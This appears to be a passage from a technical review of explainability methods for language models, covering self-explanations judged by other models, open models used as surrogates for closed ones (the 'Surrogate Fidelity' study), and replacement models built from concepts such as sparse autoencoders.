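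As a simplified example, suppose an explanation points to the right answer 65% of the time and every judge follows it. A judge that would have been right 55% of the time without it gains 10 percentage points, while one that would have been right 80% of the time loses 15. The trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and the strong judges could already predict a lot from the conversation. The measured gain therefore depends on the judge as well as the explanation, and a misleading explanation can look useful when tested with a weak judge.

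Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with a positive one from Mayne and colleagues (2026), in which language models explained their own classifications of tabular data. These classifications may be easier to explain than odd behaviour in long conversations, because tables have a fixed set of features.

Training worked better when the target only had to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour. On new cases, its AUC was then within 3 points of Opus 4.8's. But a second model trained on the same experimental data about the target predicted the target's behaviour just as well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

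### An open model in place of a closed one

Experiments on a model's internal activity require access to its weights, which companies often keep private. Researchers may therefore study an open model and hope that the results also apply to a closed one. The open model then serves as a surrogate, but unlike the bank's tree, it wasn't fitted to the target and is itself a large network that people can't read, though they can examine its internals.

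Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested such substitutions with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For a yes-or-no question x, they used the log-odds

ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which can be computed from the probabilities that some closed models report. They compared pairs of models at three levels:

- *Prediction* fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) between the two models' log-odds.
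- *Attribution* fidelity is the squared correlation between the changes in log-odds when the researchers delete one sentence at a time.
- *Mechanistic* fidelity compares what happens inside the models, such as which words they attend to, and requires access to both.

On 3,270 questions about short passages, the median pair of models had a prediction fidelity of 0.72 but an attribution fidelity of 0.45. The models often agreed on the answer but differed on which sentences mattered. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.17. External fidelity therefore did not guarantee internal fidelity here either.

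However, much of the gap between prediction and attribution comes from how the correlation works. Suppose two models have average log-odds of +3 on questions whose answer is yes and −3 on the others. Around these averages, their log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 1, in ways that are completely unrelated. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the correlation is 9/10 and r² is 0.81, just because both models usually know the answer. Deleting a sentence measures a change from each model's own starting point, so this shared difference cancels out. Separating the questions by their true answer removes it from prediction fidelity too:

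| Questions included | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| True answer is no, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap largely disappears within each answer and reverses when both models are right. The last two rows cover a selected part of the data, so they don't prove that attributions generally transfer better than predictions, but they undermine any simple rule that models agree more on answers than on reasons. An attribution fidelity of 0.45 is still too low to assume that an open model's attributions hold for a closed one.

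Internal similarity was no better a guide. Average attention patterns were similar across the open models (median r² of 0.90), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions (median r² of 0.002). Deleting a sentence also changed the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.84), but agreement was low on how far the change pointed towards yes or no (0.20).

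A substitute can still work for particular questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of cases where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed in 29% of these cases, and choosing by word overlap with the question or a similar measure would succeed in 63%. In the other two thirds, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. Its success rate was no better on the questions where it was most confident, so its confidence is not a reliable sign that its explanation transfers.

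### Replacement models built from internal features

A surrogate can also reuse part of the network it explains. In a *replacement model*, researchers rewrite some of the network's internal activity in terms of features that people can read, and let the rest of the network continue from there. The concept methods in the ConSim experiments define one. If the lower part of the network turns a text x into internal activity and the upper part turns this activity into a class, the replacement is

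r(x) = upper(decode(encode(lower(x))))

where *encode* converts the activity into concept strengths and *decode* converts them back. If the concepts lose nothing, r and f always agree. Otherwise, the share of texts on which they agree is the same fidelity measure that applies to the bank's tree.

A replacement can match the network perfectly without its concepts being easy to use. As a baseline, Poché and colleagues treated each unit of internal activity as a concept. This changes nothing in the network, so the replacement matches it on every text. Yet across all the settings with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, three methods that combine units into new concepts, including sparse autoencoders, ranked higher for simulatability. Two other methods, which compress the activity into as few dimensions as possible, ranked below giving no explanation. Across methods, simulatability rankings tended to rise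 with faithfulness and fall with complexity. Leaked class names may have affected these rankings too.

The best-ranked method, non-negative matrix factorisation, works only if the network's activations are never negative. The researchers had to fine-tune their networks to meet this condition, so the explanations describe altered networks. They also placed the concepts just before the final layer. Explanations built there can show how the concepts lead to a class, but not how the earlier layers turn the text into concepts.
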